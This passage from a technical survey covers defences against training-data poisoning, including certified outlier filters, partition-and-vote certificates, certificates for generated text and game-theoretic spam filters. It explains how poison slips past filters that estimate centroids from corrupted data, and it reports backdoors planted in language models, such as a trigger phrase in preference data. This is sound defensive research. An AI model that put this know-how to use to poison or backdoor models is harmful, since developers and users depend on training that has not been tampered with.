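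‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ r_y (the sphere rule) and

|(x − μ_y)·(μ_y − μ₋y)| ≤ s_y (the slab rule).

The sphere rule limits the distance from the centroid in every direction. The slab rule limits it only along the line between the two centroids, the direction that matters most for telling the classes apart. The designer chooses the limits r_y and s_y.

The attacker knows the clean data and the filter, and adds ηn poisoned examples to n clean ones. (Here η is measured against the clean data, so "30% poison" means 23% of the combined dataset.) The defender trains on everything that passes the filter. Since losses are never negative, the loss on the clean examples cannot exceed the loss on the clean and poisoned examples together. The damage is therefore at most

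max over poison P of [ min over models f of (clean loss + loss on P) ].

This is hard to compute, because every possible set of poison leads to a different trained model. Steinhardt and colleagues swap the maximum and the minimum, so that the attacker chooses the poison after the model is fixed. That can only help the attacker, so the result is still an upper limit. It is also much easier to calculate. Against a fixed model, the attacker does best by placing all the poison at the one point that passes the filter with the highest loss. The limit becomes

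min over f of [ L(f) + η × max over (x, y) in F of ℓ(f(x), y) ],

where L(f) is the model's average loss on the clean data and F is the set of examples that would pass the filter.

Any model gives a valid limit, even if another model would give a lower one. For example, suppose a model has an average clean loss of 0.04, and no example that passes the filter can have a loss above 0.2. With 30% poison, the limit is 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.10. To lower the limit, the algorithm repeatedly finds the worst point for the current model and adjusts the model to fit that point better. These points also form a real attack, so the researchers can compare the limit with damage they know to be possible. If the loss is convex, like the hinge loss, and the filter is fixed in advance, the gap between the limit and the training loss this attack causes shrinks as the dataset grows.

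The calculation assumes that the model's loss on new data is close to its loss on the clean training data, which a large sample and suitable regularisation can ensure. It also assumes that deleting genuine outliers has little effect on the model. The second assumption is harder to accept, because the paper's illustrations set each rule to exclude 30% of the clean data.

The table shows the error rates of a support vector machine trained on the data this filter keeps. The columns for true centroids assume that the defender knows the average of each class in the clean data.

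| Task | Error without poison | Amount of poison | Highest error found, true centroids | Certified limit, true centroids | Error with centroids estimated from poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 1% | 30% | at most 4% | 7% | 40% |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | 1% | 30% | at most 4% | 10% | 22% |
| Film reviews | 12% | 3% | 23% | – | – |

With true centroids, the filter protected both image tasks even against a large amount of poison. On film reviews, a tenth as much poison nearly doubled the error. The reviews contain 89,527 different words, most of them irrelevant to whether the reviewer liked the film, and the centroids of the two classes are close together. An attacker can therefore write a harmful review that is no further from the centroid than many genuine ones. A spam dataset was also much easier to attack than the images, so a filter's success on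 images is a poor guide to its success on text.

Steinhardt and colleagues meant the calculation for assessing a filter at the design stage, because it requires clean data that a designer under attack would not have. The limit applies only to convex losses, so it does not cover neural networks. It is also a limit on the average loss, so a backdoor is still possible.

### When poison changes the filter

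The last column of the table is the most realistic, because a designer usually has to estimate the centroids from the data the filter is meant to clean. Suppose a class has 50 genuine emails whose values on one feature average 0, and the filter deletes anything more than 10 away from the centroid. If the filter used the true centroid, it would delete poison at 16. But if the attacker adds 30 emails at 16, the estimated centroid moves to 30 × 16/80 = 6. The poison is now 10 away and passes, while the filter deletes a genuine email at −5 because it is 11 away.

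In the digits experiment, the attacker put almost all the poison at one point. This moved a centroid, which rotated the slab and let the poison lie far outside the region the original filter would have allowed. Small amounts of poison had much less effect, and Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both image tasks with 5% poison or less.

The same circularity affects the other methods. Trimmed-loss training and reweighting both begin with a model trained on all the data, including the poison. If that model fits the poison well, the poison has a low loss and is kept, while genuine examples that contradict it have a high loss and may be removed or down-weighted. Nelson and colleagues' rule takes its test emails from the existing training pool, which may already contain attacks.

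The most direct solution is a small trusted sample, which the designer can use to calculate the centroids or test the model. Without one, the designer can estimate the centroids robustly, with methods such as the median for a single feature or the variance-based filter for many. In a game-theoretic defence, the designer instead chooses the filter's strength at random.

### How to test a filter

Koh and colleagues later found that many common filters fail against attackers who know them, and warned that a defence tested only on basic attacks can seem safer than it is.

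1. **Measure what the filter removes from clean data.** The designer runs it on trusted examples and counts the deletions for each kind of example. Overall accuracy may not reveal the loss of a rare kind, such as the fake invoices. The designer should also compare models trained with and without the filter, since a deleted example may or may not have mattered.

2. **Assume the attacker knows the rule and its settings.** Steinhardt and colleagues point out that security experts consider it poor practice to rely on secrecy, and that a determined attacker can often work out the details. The designer should therefore search for the most harmful poison that still passes. Simple attacks are a weak substitute. In their tests, copying clean examples with the opposite label did much less damage than the attack their algorithm found. The designer must also fit the filter to the poisoned data each time,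 because a filter fitted to clean data cannot reveal the problem of moving centroids.

3. **Vary the true and the assumed corruption rates separately.** For example, the designer could test filters set for 1%, 5% and 10% corruption on data with 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 30% poison. The results at 0% show the cost of using the filter when nothing is wrong. The cases where the true rate exceeds the assumed one show how badly it fails when the designer has been too optimistic. A test that stopped at 5% would have missed the collapse on the digit task.

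### Filtering web-scale data

Developers who collect billions of examples from the web have to filter them automatically. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes three systems for filtering images. LAION reduced between 12 and 15 billion captioned images to 5.85 billion, mainly by checking how well each caption matched its image. The standard filter in DataComp, a benchmark for filtering methods, starts with 12.8 billion image-caption pairs and keeps the 30% that match best. For its image model DINOv2, Meta selected 142 million images from 1.2 billion based on their similarity to images in trusted collections.

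These filters, designed to improve quality, remove a lot of noise, but a poisoned image can pass them if it has a suitable caption or closely resembles a trusted image. Ordinary processing probably also stops most crude attempts to poison text, since only an estimated 0.13% of poisoned web comments would survive it, but an attacker can post more comments.

Gupta and Passerone propose a separate detector for poisoned images. It converts each image into a list of numbers with an existing model, then uses a simple classifier to distinguish normal images from altered ones. In a test with 1,000 images, the best version made no errors, even when trained on only 100 of them. However, the altered images in training and testing came from the same standard technique, which makes small pixel changes to fool a classifier that has already been trained. The result is therefore weak evidence that the detector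 would recognise an unfamiliar kind of poison in a dataset of billions.

NIST concluded in 2025 that sanitisation works better when an attacker controls a fairly large part of the data, and less well against stealthy poisoning. It notes that most backdoor defences were designed for image classifiers and fixed triggers. Some of these filters failed to protect malware detectors when the poisoned examples had correct labels. NIST also cites a finding that backdoors are indistinguishable from natural features of the data without assumptions about the attack, which means no filter can catch them all on statistical grounds alone.

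A filter's output is also hard to interpret when poisoned documents are rare. Suppose a collection of 155 million documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and a filter catches 99% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It removes about 248 poisoned documents and 155,000 genuine ones. Losing so little genuine text would hardly affect the model. But only about one in 600 of the removed documents is poisoned, so a person checking a sample of them could easily conclude there had been no attack.

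For these reasons, NIST recommends combining sanitisation with controls on who can change the data, and with records of where each item came from and whether anyone has altered it. After an attack, these records can also help investigators trace a model's misbehaviour to the examples that caused it.

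## Proving how many altered examples a model withstands

A designer who cannot find the poisoned examples in a dataset may still be able to prove that a small number of them makes no difference. Researchers call such a proof a certificate. Steinhardt and colleagues calculated approximate limits for outlier removal, but these cover a model's average loss, so they do not rule out a backdoor. Other certificates cover one prediction at a time. For a given email, the designer calculates how many training examples an attacker would have to alter before the filter could give a different answer. This kind of certificate can apply to an email that contains a trigger, as it can to any other input.

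### Partition and vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced the method that much of the later work builds on. The designer divides the training set into k parts, trains a separate model on each part and lets the models vote on every new input. A hash function, a fixed rule that turns any example into a whole number, assigns each example to a part. For images, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values, divided the total by k and used the remainder as the part number.

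An example's part therefore depends only on the example itself, so adding or deleting other examples never moves it. Training on the same part must also always produce the same model, so the designer sorts the examples in each part and fixes the random seed.

Suppose 1,000 models sort an email into one of three folders. "Spam" gets 620 votes, "personal" gets 300 and "newsletters" gets 80. If an attacker inserts or deletes one training email, only one part changes, and so at most one model changes its vote. At worst that model switches from "spam" to "personal", which narrows the gap of 320 by two. After 160 such changes, the worst possible result is a tie at 460 votes each. A fixed rule breaks ties, so the attacker needs 160 or 161 changes to overturn the result, depending on which folder the rule favours. In general, if the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the prediction withstands

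⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2⌋

insertions and deletions, where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down.

Replacing an example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the old and new versions can fall in different parts of the training set. The same vote therefore withstands only about 80 replacements.

The proof holds whatever the altered emails contain. It holds even if a single bad email gives the attacker complete control of a model, and even if the attacker knows the hash function and puts every bad email in a different part. It also applies when the designer's own data is already poisoned. If 100 of the training emails are poison, the 620 to 300 vote is wide enough to guarantee that models trained without them would have chosen the same folder.

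### What the vote costs

With 1,000 parts, each model is trained on a thousandth of the data. The table shows how this affected accuracy in Levine and Feizi's experiments, which gave the first certificates of this kind and are now mainly of historical interest. The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions for which at least half of the test images were both correctly classified and certified.

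| Data | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of a single part's model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood by half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| 50,000 small photographs | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| 50,000 small photographs | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
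| 50,000 small photographs | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | – |

Twenty digits per model were enough for a good vote, but photographs are harder to learn. With 1,000 parts, the vote was wrong on more than half of the photographs, so fewer than half could be both correct and certified at any budget.

Much less accuracy is lost if the attacker can change only labels. All the models can then learn from the full set of unlabelled images, and only the labels have to be divided among them. Trained this way, 1,000 models voting together classified 89% of the photographs correctly, and the predictions for half of the test images withstood 392 flipped labels.

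Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tried the method on about 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes. A single model was right 52.5% of the time. Dividing the data among 16 models reduced this to 18.3%, and the method could then certify a prediction against at most eight changes to the data. The 16 models were smaller than the single one, so training took less time in total, 2.9 hours instead of 5.3, but classifying 50,000 images took 78 seconds instead of 14.

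Wang and Feizi suggest choosing the number of parts by dividing the size of the dataset by the number of examples one model needs to come close to the target accuracy. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that the same ratio limits every possible defence. If accurate prediction takes n clean examples, no defence would withstand more than N/n poisoned examples in a dataset of N, up to a constant factor. Partition and vote comes close to this limit with the most data-efficient models, because it can train N/n accurate models, and a nearly unanimous vote among them withstands about half that many changes. The paper verifies the conjecture only in particular cases.

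With k models, this method can certify resistance to at most k/2 altered examples, even if every model agrees. Souly and colleagues found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in a language model. To rule out that attack, a developer would need at least 500 models, each trained on a five-hundredth of the text.

Real attacks usually need more poisoned examples than the proof assumes, because one bad example seldom controls a model. Wang and Feizi put a large black patch on 32 training images and relabelled them all as one target class. The backdoor worked on 70% of test images with a single model but 23% with 16 models, even though 32 altered images count as 64 changes, eight times the most that the proof could cover with 16 models. Each of the 16 models saw only about two poisoned images, though the poisoned share of its data was unchanged, which fits the evidence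 that backdoors depend mainly on the number of poisoned examples. With 384 poisoned images, the vote gave almost no protection.

### Other routes to a guarantee

Bagging trains each model on its own random sample of the data. Several models may then see the same bad example, and the guarantee holds only with high probability, because the designer has to estimate how an unlimited number of models would vote. Splitting the data into fixed, separate parts makes the guarantee certain, and Levine and Feizi calculated that this gives up little in return. With 60,000 images, 50 per model and 200 flipped labels, a random sample contains a flipped label 15.4% of the time, while at most 16.7% of fixed parts contain one. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves on this method by letting the parts overlap in a planned way.

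The designer can also add randomness to the training data, for example by flipping every label with a fixed probability, and take the consensus of models trained on many noisy versions. A few flips by an attacker then change the consensus only slightly. For linear classifiers, a formula gives the consensus without training thousands of models. Levine and Feizi report that the version for labels could not certify most handwritten digits against 200 flips, and that a version that added noise to the images certified them only against distortions equivalent to at most two pixels across 13,007 images.

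Both approaches change how the model learns or answers. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) instead analyses the training of a single ordinary model. Training adjusts the parameters in many small steps, and at each step the method calculates a range for every parameter that contains any value an attacker could produce within the budget. If every model within the final ranges gives an email the same label, no permitted attack can change that label. The method covers attackers who alter many examples slightly and attackers who replace a few with anything they like.

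These ranges are usually too wide. If an attack can raise one weight only by lowering another, separate ranges still allow both to be high. The next step of the calculation includes that impossible combination, so the excess grows during training. *MIBP-Cert* (2024) calculates tighter ranges with mixed-integer programming, a way of finding the best solution when some variables must be whole numbers. It reports much better certified accuracy, especially for larger perturbations.

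### Exact certificates for ordinary training

A certification method is sound if all its certificates are true, and complete if it also certifies every prediction that really is safe. Methods based on ranges are sound but incomplete. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, gave the first method for ordinary, unmodified training that is both. It writes the attack, the whole of training and the final test as one problem,

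max over S′ in T of errors(M(S′)),

where T is the collection of datasets the attacker could produce, M is the training procedure and "errors" counts the trained model's mistakes on a test set.

For each training example, a variable sᵢ equals 1 if the attacker alters that example and 0 if not, and the sum of these variables cannot exceed the attacker's budget. Further equations describe each training step exactly. The solver searches for attacks, each of which shows that a certain number of errors is possible, and also proves upper limits on the errors any attack could cause. When the largest number of errors found equals the lowest upper limit, that number is the exact worst case. If time runs out first, the upper limit is still a valid certificate.

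So far this works only for very small problems. All the experiments used a model with a single linear layer, and the training sets contained 80 flowers with four measurements each, 100 artificial points with nine features each, or 320 diabetes patients with ten features each. On the artificial points, the solver could prove the exact worst case within one hour only if the attacker flipped fewer than six labels. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100, and 1.2 billion ways to choose six.

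The certificate also applies to a single random seed and data order, and each altered example must take the place of the original. It therefore covers altered and replaced examples, but not changes in the dataset's size.

The method is already useful for checking other methods. In the same experiments, the range-based methods could not certify any correct predictions, which Sosnin and colleagues attribute to the small size of the datasets. Their solver also finds the most harmful attacks. On the diabetes data, it altered the target values of 50 patients so that the training loss oscillated instead of settling.

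### Certificates for generated text

A certificate for a classifier covers one choice from a short list, but a language model chooses one token after another from a vocabulary of around 50,000, and each choice affects all later ones. Most changes are also harmless, since an answer that starts with "To" may be just as good as one that starts with "You". *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore distinguishes stability, which guarantees that no attack within the budget can change the text, from validity, which guarantees that no such attack can produce a particular harmful output.

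Suppose 1,000 models vote on the first word of an answer. "You" gets 400 votes, "To" gets 390 and the first word of a dangerous instruction gets 10, with the rest scattered. About five changes are enough to turn "You" into "To", so stability is weak. To make the dangerous word win, the attacker has to overtake both leaders. This takes the fewest changes if the attacker moves votes from "You" to the dangerous word until "You" is level with "To", then moves votes from both equally. The total is about 257 changes. Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm calculates this number for any target.

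For longer text, the models vote on each token in turn, given the text so far, and the certificate for a passage is the lowest certificate among its tokens. The models can also vote on whole phrases. With five-token phrases, checking validity takes about a fifth of the computing time, but models that word the same idea differently split the vote.

Ghitu and Wicker first tested an agent that chooses which of 150 software tools to call. They split 50,000 training examples into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each. For the median request, an attacker would need at least 249 changes to make the agent call a different tool, which is 0.5% of the dataset and almost the maximum of 250. They count an edited example as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, so about 125 edits could be enough.

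The agent chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. The paper does not compare it with a single model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples, so it is unclear how much the partition reduces accuracy. A response took 150 seconds instead of 0.3 when one graphics processor ran the 500 models in turn. Running them in parallel would remove the delay but not reduce the total computation. Fine-tuning only the last three layers was about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median certificate to 163 changes.

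They also tested training on human preferences, this time with 20 parts, so no certificate for a single prompt could exceed ten changes. The table gives the percentage of prompts whose first token was certified against nine changes.

| Model | Stable, simple vote | Stable, with run-off | Valid, separate attack on each prompt | Valid, one attack on 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 1 billion parameters | 45.5 | 62.0 | 54.8 | 99.0 |
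| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 9.6 | 42.4 | 26.2 | 95.5 |
| Qwen 1.5, 4 billion | 22.5 | 53.9 | 38.6 | 92.6 |

A run-off, which adds a second round of voting, greatly improves stability. The last column is much higher than the one before it because the attacker has to harm all 100 prompts with the same nine changes, instead of choosing a different nine for each prompt.

Finally, Ghitu and Wicker poisoned about 10% of the preference data with an existing backdoor attack. After the trigger "What do you think?", the poisoned model was supposed to mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla or immigration. In the worst cases, the attack succeeded 40% to 48% of the time against a single model and less than 6% of the time against the vote. The vote did better in all 24 comparisons of model, subject and sampling setting.

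This fall was measured but not proven, because 10% of the data is far more than ten examples. The attack was not designed to defeat a vote. Each of the 20 models trained for 250 steps, compared with 5,000 for the single model, so shorter training may explain part of the difference.

### Attackers who watch and adapt

The certificates so far assume that the attacker corrupts a dataset once, before training. When a model learns continuously from its users, an attacker can observe each update and choose the next poisoned example accordingly. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) gave the first general certificates for this case in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*.

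In their setting, each new example comes from the attacker with probability η, and the attacker may send anything within a permitted set. Let θ be the model's current parameters, θ′ the parameters after the next update, z the attacker's example and ℓ(θ) the harm done by a model with parameters θ. Bose and colleagues proved that for any function λ the designer chooses, the long-run average harm is at most

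max over θ and z of [ E λ(θ′) + ℓ(θ) − λ(θ) ],

where E is the expected value over the next update. In the long run λ(θ′) and λ(θ) have the same average, because each new set of parameters becomes the next old one. The average of the whole expression is therefore the average harm, which cannot exceed the maximum.

For example, suppose a program keeps a running estimate θ of an average and moves it a fraction a of the way towards each new value. Genuine values average 0. The attacker can send any value z up to 10 and wants a high estimate, so ℓ(θ) = θ. The expected new estimate is (1 − a)θ + aηz. If the designer chooses λ(θ) = θ/a, everything in the brackets cancels except ηz. With η at 5%, ηz is at most 0.5, so the estimate can be at most 0.5 too high on average, however closely the attacker watches it.

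Finding a good λ is much harder for realistic models, and Bose and colleagues did so only for estimating averages and for linear classifiers. They also used the certificates to choose settings such as the learning rate, by minimising the loss on clean data plus a multiple of the certified harm. Because the designer does not know the future data, they averaged this sum over similar tasks, using other pairs of digits, for example, to prepare a classifier for telling 1s from 7s. None of the attacks they tried, at corruption rates of 1% to 5%, exceeded the certified harm.

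This attacker has an objective and a strategy, like a player in a game, but the certificate is an upper bound on harm, not an equilibrium. At a Nash equilibrium, neither side gains by changing its strategy alone, so finding one requires knowing what each side gains and loses. The certificate covers every strategy the attacker could use, including poor ones, and does not account for any drawbacks of poisoning for the attacker. The bound may also exceed the harm any attacker could do. Even an exact maximum would predict an attacker's behaviour only if the attacker valued exactly the harm the designer measured and had no drawbacks to weigh against it.

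### Learners that abstain

The certificates for single predictions described above guarantee only that an answer would stay the same, not that it is correct. Robustly reliable learners, which Balcan and colleagues proposed in 2022, guarantee that an answer is correct and abstain when they cannot guarantee this. *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* (Blum and Saless, 2025) describes and extends this idea.

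The guarantee assumes that the true rule belongs to a known class, such as the linear classifiers. Suppose the best-fitting rule in the class that would block a certain email disagrees with 12 training labels, and the best-fitting rule that would deliver it disagrees with 40. If delivering were correct, the true rule would disagree with at least 40 training labels, and all of those examples would have to be corrupt. So if at most 39 examples are corrupt, blocking is correct. A designer who allows for 50 corrupt examples cannot exclude either answer, so the learner abstains.

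This method uses all the data for every answer, unlike partition and vote, but it generally has to retrain the classifier for each new email. Balcan and colleagues found an efficient algorithm for linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin, when the inputs follow a log-concave distribution.

Flexible classes of rules cause a more basic problem. The learner has to abstain on an email if two rules in the class fit the training data perfectly but disagree about that email. With a class that can fit almost anything, this would happen on nearly every new email.

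Blum and Saless use a measure of how complicated a rule is to establish when a predicted label is correct despite corrupted data. The designer supplies a corruption budget, and the learner returns a label with two levels of complexity. The lower level is the complexity of the simplest rule that fits the data within the budget and gives this label. The upper level is the complexity of the simplest rule that fits the data within the budget but gives a different label. The label is correct if the corruption is within the budget and the true rule's complexity is below the upper level.

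Suppose the training emails are legitimate if less than 10% of their letters are capitals and spam otherwise, and a rule's complexity is the number of times it switches between the two labels as the share of capitals rises. The simplest rule switches once. A rule that labels an email with 30% capitals legitimate would need a small legitimate range among the spam, which takes three switches. The email is therefore certainly spam if the true rule has fewer than three. But only two spam examples might lie between the boundary and an email with 11% capitals. If up to two training examples may be poisoned, both of these could be, and the boundary could then move past the email without adding a switch, so the learner abstains.

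### How to read a certificate

A certified number means little unless the reader knows what kind of change it counts. On the same 50,000 training photographs, Levine and Feizi's certificates for half the test images covered 392 changes to labels but only nine insertions or deletions. Nine changes are 0.018% of the data and allow only four replaced photographs, since each replacement is a deletion plus an insertion. The label certificates give no guarantee against outsiders who can submit whole examples.

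The share of predictions a certificate covers matters as much as the number of changes it withstands. The certificate of nine changes came with a clean accuracy of 70%, but only half of the test images were both correct and certified at that level. An attacker who targets one email needs only that email to be uncertified. The designer should therefore check the certificates for the inputs that matter most, such as the fake invoices, as well as the median. A wrong answer can also have a high certificate if most of the models make the same mistake.

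The fair baseline for a certified model's accuracy is a single ordinary model trained on all the data and tested without an attack. Comparisons with an untrained model or another certified method don't show how much accuracy is lost in exchange for the guarantee.

A designer can sometimes reduce this drawback by grouping examples by source. The attacker in the earlier example could submit 20 of the designer's 1,000 emails, five from each of four accounts. If the hash function assigns emails individually, those 20 emails can change 20 votes, and withstanding them takes at least 40 models that all agree, each trained on about 25 emails. If the designer hashes the account name instead, all the emails from one account fall in the same part, so the attacker can change only four votes. Then 20 models, each trained on about 50 emails, can withstand the attack whenever they vote 15 to 5.

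## Designing the defence as a game, and how that differs

A robust method prepares for the most harmful corruption within a limit, while a game-theoretic defence prepares for the corruption that the designer expects the attacker to choose. Predicting the attack correctly lets the designer give up less accuracy, but a wrong prediction can leave the model open to an attack that a robust method would have withstood.

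### Worst-case training as a game

Worst-case training is already a zero-sum game. The designer chooses the model, an opponent chooses the data from the uncertainty set, and whatever the designer loses, the opponent gains. The designer's best fixed choice is the model whose highest loss is lowest, which is what worst-case training looks for. The opponent aims only to increase the designer's loss and faces no penalty for changes inside the set.

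A game-theoretic defence gives the attacker a separate cost function. Let D(f, S) be the designer's cost when the model is f and the data are S, and let A(f, S) be the attacker's. If A is simply −D, the game is zero-sum. Otherwise designers usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair (f\*, S\*) for which

D(f\*, S\*) ≤ D(f, S\*) for every f, and

A(f\*, S\*) ≤ A(f\*, S) for every S.

Neither player can then do better by changing alone.

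Suppose a designer must choose between a strict filter and a light one, and an attacker between a crude attack and a subtle one.

| | Crude attack | Subtle attack |
|---|---|---|
| Strict filter | Designer loses 5, attacker gains 0 | Designer loses 6, attacker gains 2 |
| Light filter | Designer loses 12, attacker gains 1 | Designer loses 3, attacker gains 3 |

A worst-case designer looks only at the losses. The strict filter loses at most 6 and the light one at most 12, so the strict filter is the safer choice. A game-theoretic designer also looks at the attacker's gains. The attacker gains more from the subtle attack against either filter, 2 instead of 0 and 3 instead of 1, so an attacker with these aims will use it. The light filter is then the better choice and loses only 3. The light filter and the subtle attack form a Nash equilibrium.

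The gains in the table might describe a spammer, who benefits little from wrecking a mailbox. But a rival company that wants the email service to fail might choose the crude attack. The designer would then lose 12 with the light filter, compared with 5 with the strict one. A designer who relies on the prediction loses 3 less than with the strict filter if the prediction is right, and 7 more if it is wrong.

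In a zero-sum game, the designer's equilibrium strategy guarantees a limit on the harm, because an attacker who departs from the worst attack can only do less. Other games lack this guarantee. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, warn that if the designer plays a Nash equilibrium and the attacker does not, the outcome can be arbitrarily bad for both.

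### A spam sender with costs

According to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020), the equilibria of the 2004 game between a classifier and an adversary quickly become very complex to compute, so Dalvi and colleagues proposed a simpler procedure. The designer first trains a filter as if nobody had altered the mail. The sender then finds the best way past it, the designer works out the best filter against that attack, and so on, with each player looking only one move ahead.

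Even a simple attack can do a lot of harm. Rios Insua and colleagues tested a standard spam filter against a sender who adds one word to each spam message, chosen because it is common in legitimate mail. The share of spam the filter missed rose from 19% to 50%.

Later work gave both players explicit cost functions. Brückner and Scheffer treat all senders, honest and dishonest, as a single player who rewrites each email xᵢ as xᵢ′. The filter gives a rewritten email the score w·xᵢ′, and a positive score means spam. If all n emails count equally, the designer's cost is

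(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(w·xᵢ′, yᵢ) + (α/2)‖w‖²,

and the sender's cost is

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(w·xᵢ′, −1) + (β/2n) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ′ − xᵢ‖².

The designer's loss uses the true label yᵢ, while the sender's loss uses the label −1, "legitimate", for every email, because every sender wants their mail delivered. The α term is ordinary regularisation, and the β term penalises rewriting.

The two players want opposite outcomes for spam, but both want legitimate mail to arrive. A zero-sum opponent would also rewrite honest newsletters so that the filter blocked them, which no honest sender would do.

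Brückner and Scheffer model this as a Stackelberg game, in which the designer commits to a filter and the sender sees it before rewriting anything. The designer has to predict the sender's best reply to every possible filter and pick the filter that does best against its own reply. Problems nested in this way are NP-hard even when all the formulas are linear. The researchers simplify the task by showing that the sender's best reply moves each email directly along the weights,

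xᵢ′ = xᵢ + τᵢw,

which leaves one unknown number τᵢ for each email. If the sender's loss is simply the score, τᵢ is −1/β for every email.

If a filter has weights (3, 4), which have length 5, and β is 50, the sender moves each email by 5/50 = 0.1, which lowers its score by 25/50 = 0.5. To have no hinge loss after the change, a spam message needs a margin of 1.5 beforehand, and a legitimate message needs only 0.5. Worst-case training that allows each email to move by the same 0.1 would require a margin of 1.5 for both. Modelling the sender's aim therefore raises the required margin only for spam.

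The order of moves can change the best defence. Suppose the crude attack in the earlier table earned 4 against the light filter instead of 1. An attacker who saw a light filter would now choose the crude attack, and the designer would lose 12. A designer who has to commit to one filter in public should therefore choose the strict one, which loses 6.

### When neither player sees the other's move

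Email providers do not publish full details of their filters, so a Stackelberg game may credit spammers with too much knowledge. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, keep the same kinds of cost function but have both players move at once. They argue that a rational sender can be expected to play a Nash equilibrium only under four assumptions:

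1. Both players act simultaneously.
2. Both know the two cost functions and all the actions available to each player.
3. Both try to make their own costs as low as possible.
4. The game has exactly one Nash equilibrium.

The last assumption matters because the players cannot coordinate. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right, but not if they follow different rules. Similarly, a filter from one equilibrium can do arbitrarily badly against a sender who follows another.

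At least one equilibrium exists if the losses are smooth and convex, the penalties are strongly convex and the players' choices are bounded. To guarantee that there is only one, Brückner and colleagues also require the two losses to have the same curvature and the penalties to be strong enough. For the logistic loss, with all emails counting equally, it is sufficient that

αβ ≥ 1.

If β is 8, α must be at least 0.125. If rewriting becomes four times easier, so that β is 2, α must be at least 0.5. The designer has to regularise more heavily when rewriting is easier, because the training emails are then a poorer guide to future mail.

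This theorem replaced one from 2009 whose proof Kanzow had found to be flawed. It gives a sufficient condition, and the experiments suggest that the condition is stricter than necessary. The search for an equilibrium reached the same answer from different starting points even when αβ was a quarter of the required minimum. When αβ was smaller still, some runs failed to converge or headed towards different equilibria.

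### Results on spam

Brückner and colleagues tested their filters on four collections of 75,000 to 170,000 emails each. They trained each filter on 400 early emails and tested it on later ones, which they divided by date into 20 batches per collection. They scored the filters by F-measure, which combines the share of blocked emails that are spam with the share of spam that the filter blocks, and is 1 for a perfect filter.

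The Nash support vector machine did significantly better than an ordinary one on 65 of the 80 batches and worse on 2. Compared with a machine trained for the worst-case deletion of up to 25 words from each spam message, it did better on 57 batches and worse on 3.

That comparison does not isolate the effect of the sender's aims, because the two methods also allow different changes. The worst-case opponent could only delete words, while the sender in the Nash model also added them, with an average of 18 additions and 24 deletions per spam message in the largest collection.

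Brückner and Scheffer provide a cleaner test. They compared Stackelberg filters that used the same measure to penalise the sender's changes but assumed that the sender had different aims. The filter that assumed a sender who wants delivery beat the one that assumed a zero-sum sender on 48 batches and lost on 9. This is good evidence that assuming a realistic aim helps. But the same filter beat another worst-case method, which assumes that the sender rescales features, by only 30 batches to 18, so the advantage depends heavily on which worst case the designer would otherwise have used.

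Brückner and colleagues could not be sure that real spammers play an equilibrium, so they also simulated a sender who does. The table compares the F-measure of ordinary and Nash logistic regression when this sender leaves the mail unchanged and when the sender rewrites it as the theory predicts.

| Collection | Ordinary, unchanged mail | Nash, unchanged mail | Ordinary, rewritten mail | Nash, rewritten mail |
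|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Researchers' own mail | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

On the provider's mail, the Nash filter loses 0.033 if the sender is passive and gains 0.013 if the sender plays the equilibrium. If these were the only two possibilities, the filter would be worth using only when the chance of an equilibrium sender was above about 72%. For the mailing lists, the threshold is about 14%.

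The game-theoretic filters helped little on the TREC 2007 emails, which cover only three months. Brückner and colleagues think the mail hardly changed in that time. Their advantage also shrank as the training set grew, and training them could take 150 times as long as training an ordinary filter.

It was harder to choose β, the sender's cost of rewriting, which determines how far the sender will go. The researchers tried to set it using emails more recent than the training set, but changing it had almost no effect on the F-measure for those emails, even though it mattered more on the test emails. They concluded that β is difficult to estimate without labelled examples of the future mail or other knowledge of the sender. They settled on 8 for logistic regression and 2 for the support vector machine.

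In all these games, the sender rewrites mail at application time and the training emails are assumed to be sound, so the results don't show how well the filters would withstand poisoning.

### Choosing a filter's strength at random

The simplest game for poisoning is between an attacker who places bad examples and a designer who removes outliers. In *Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Ou and Samavi, 2019), the attacker chooses how far from the centre of the data to put the poison, and the designer chooses the distance beyond which the filter deletes everything. Poison that survives the filter does more harm the further out it is. A tighter filter removes more poison but also more genuine examples.

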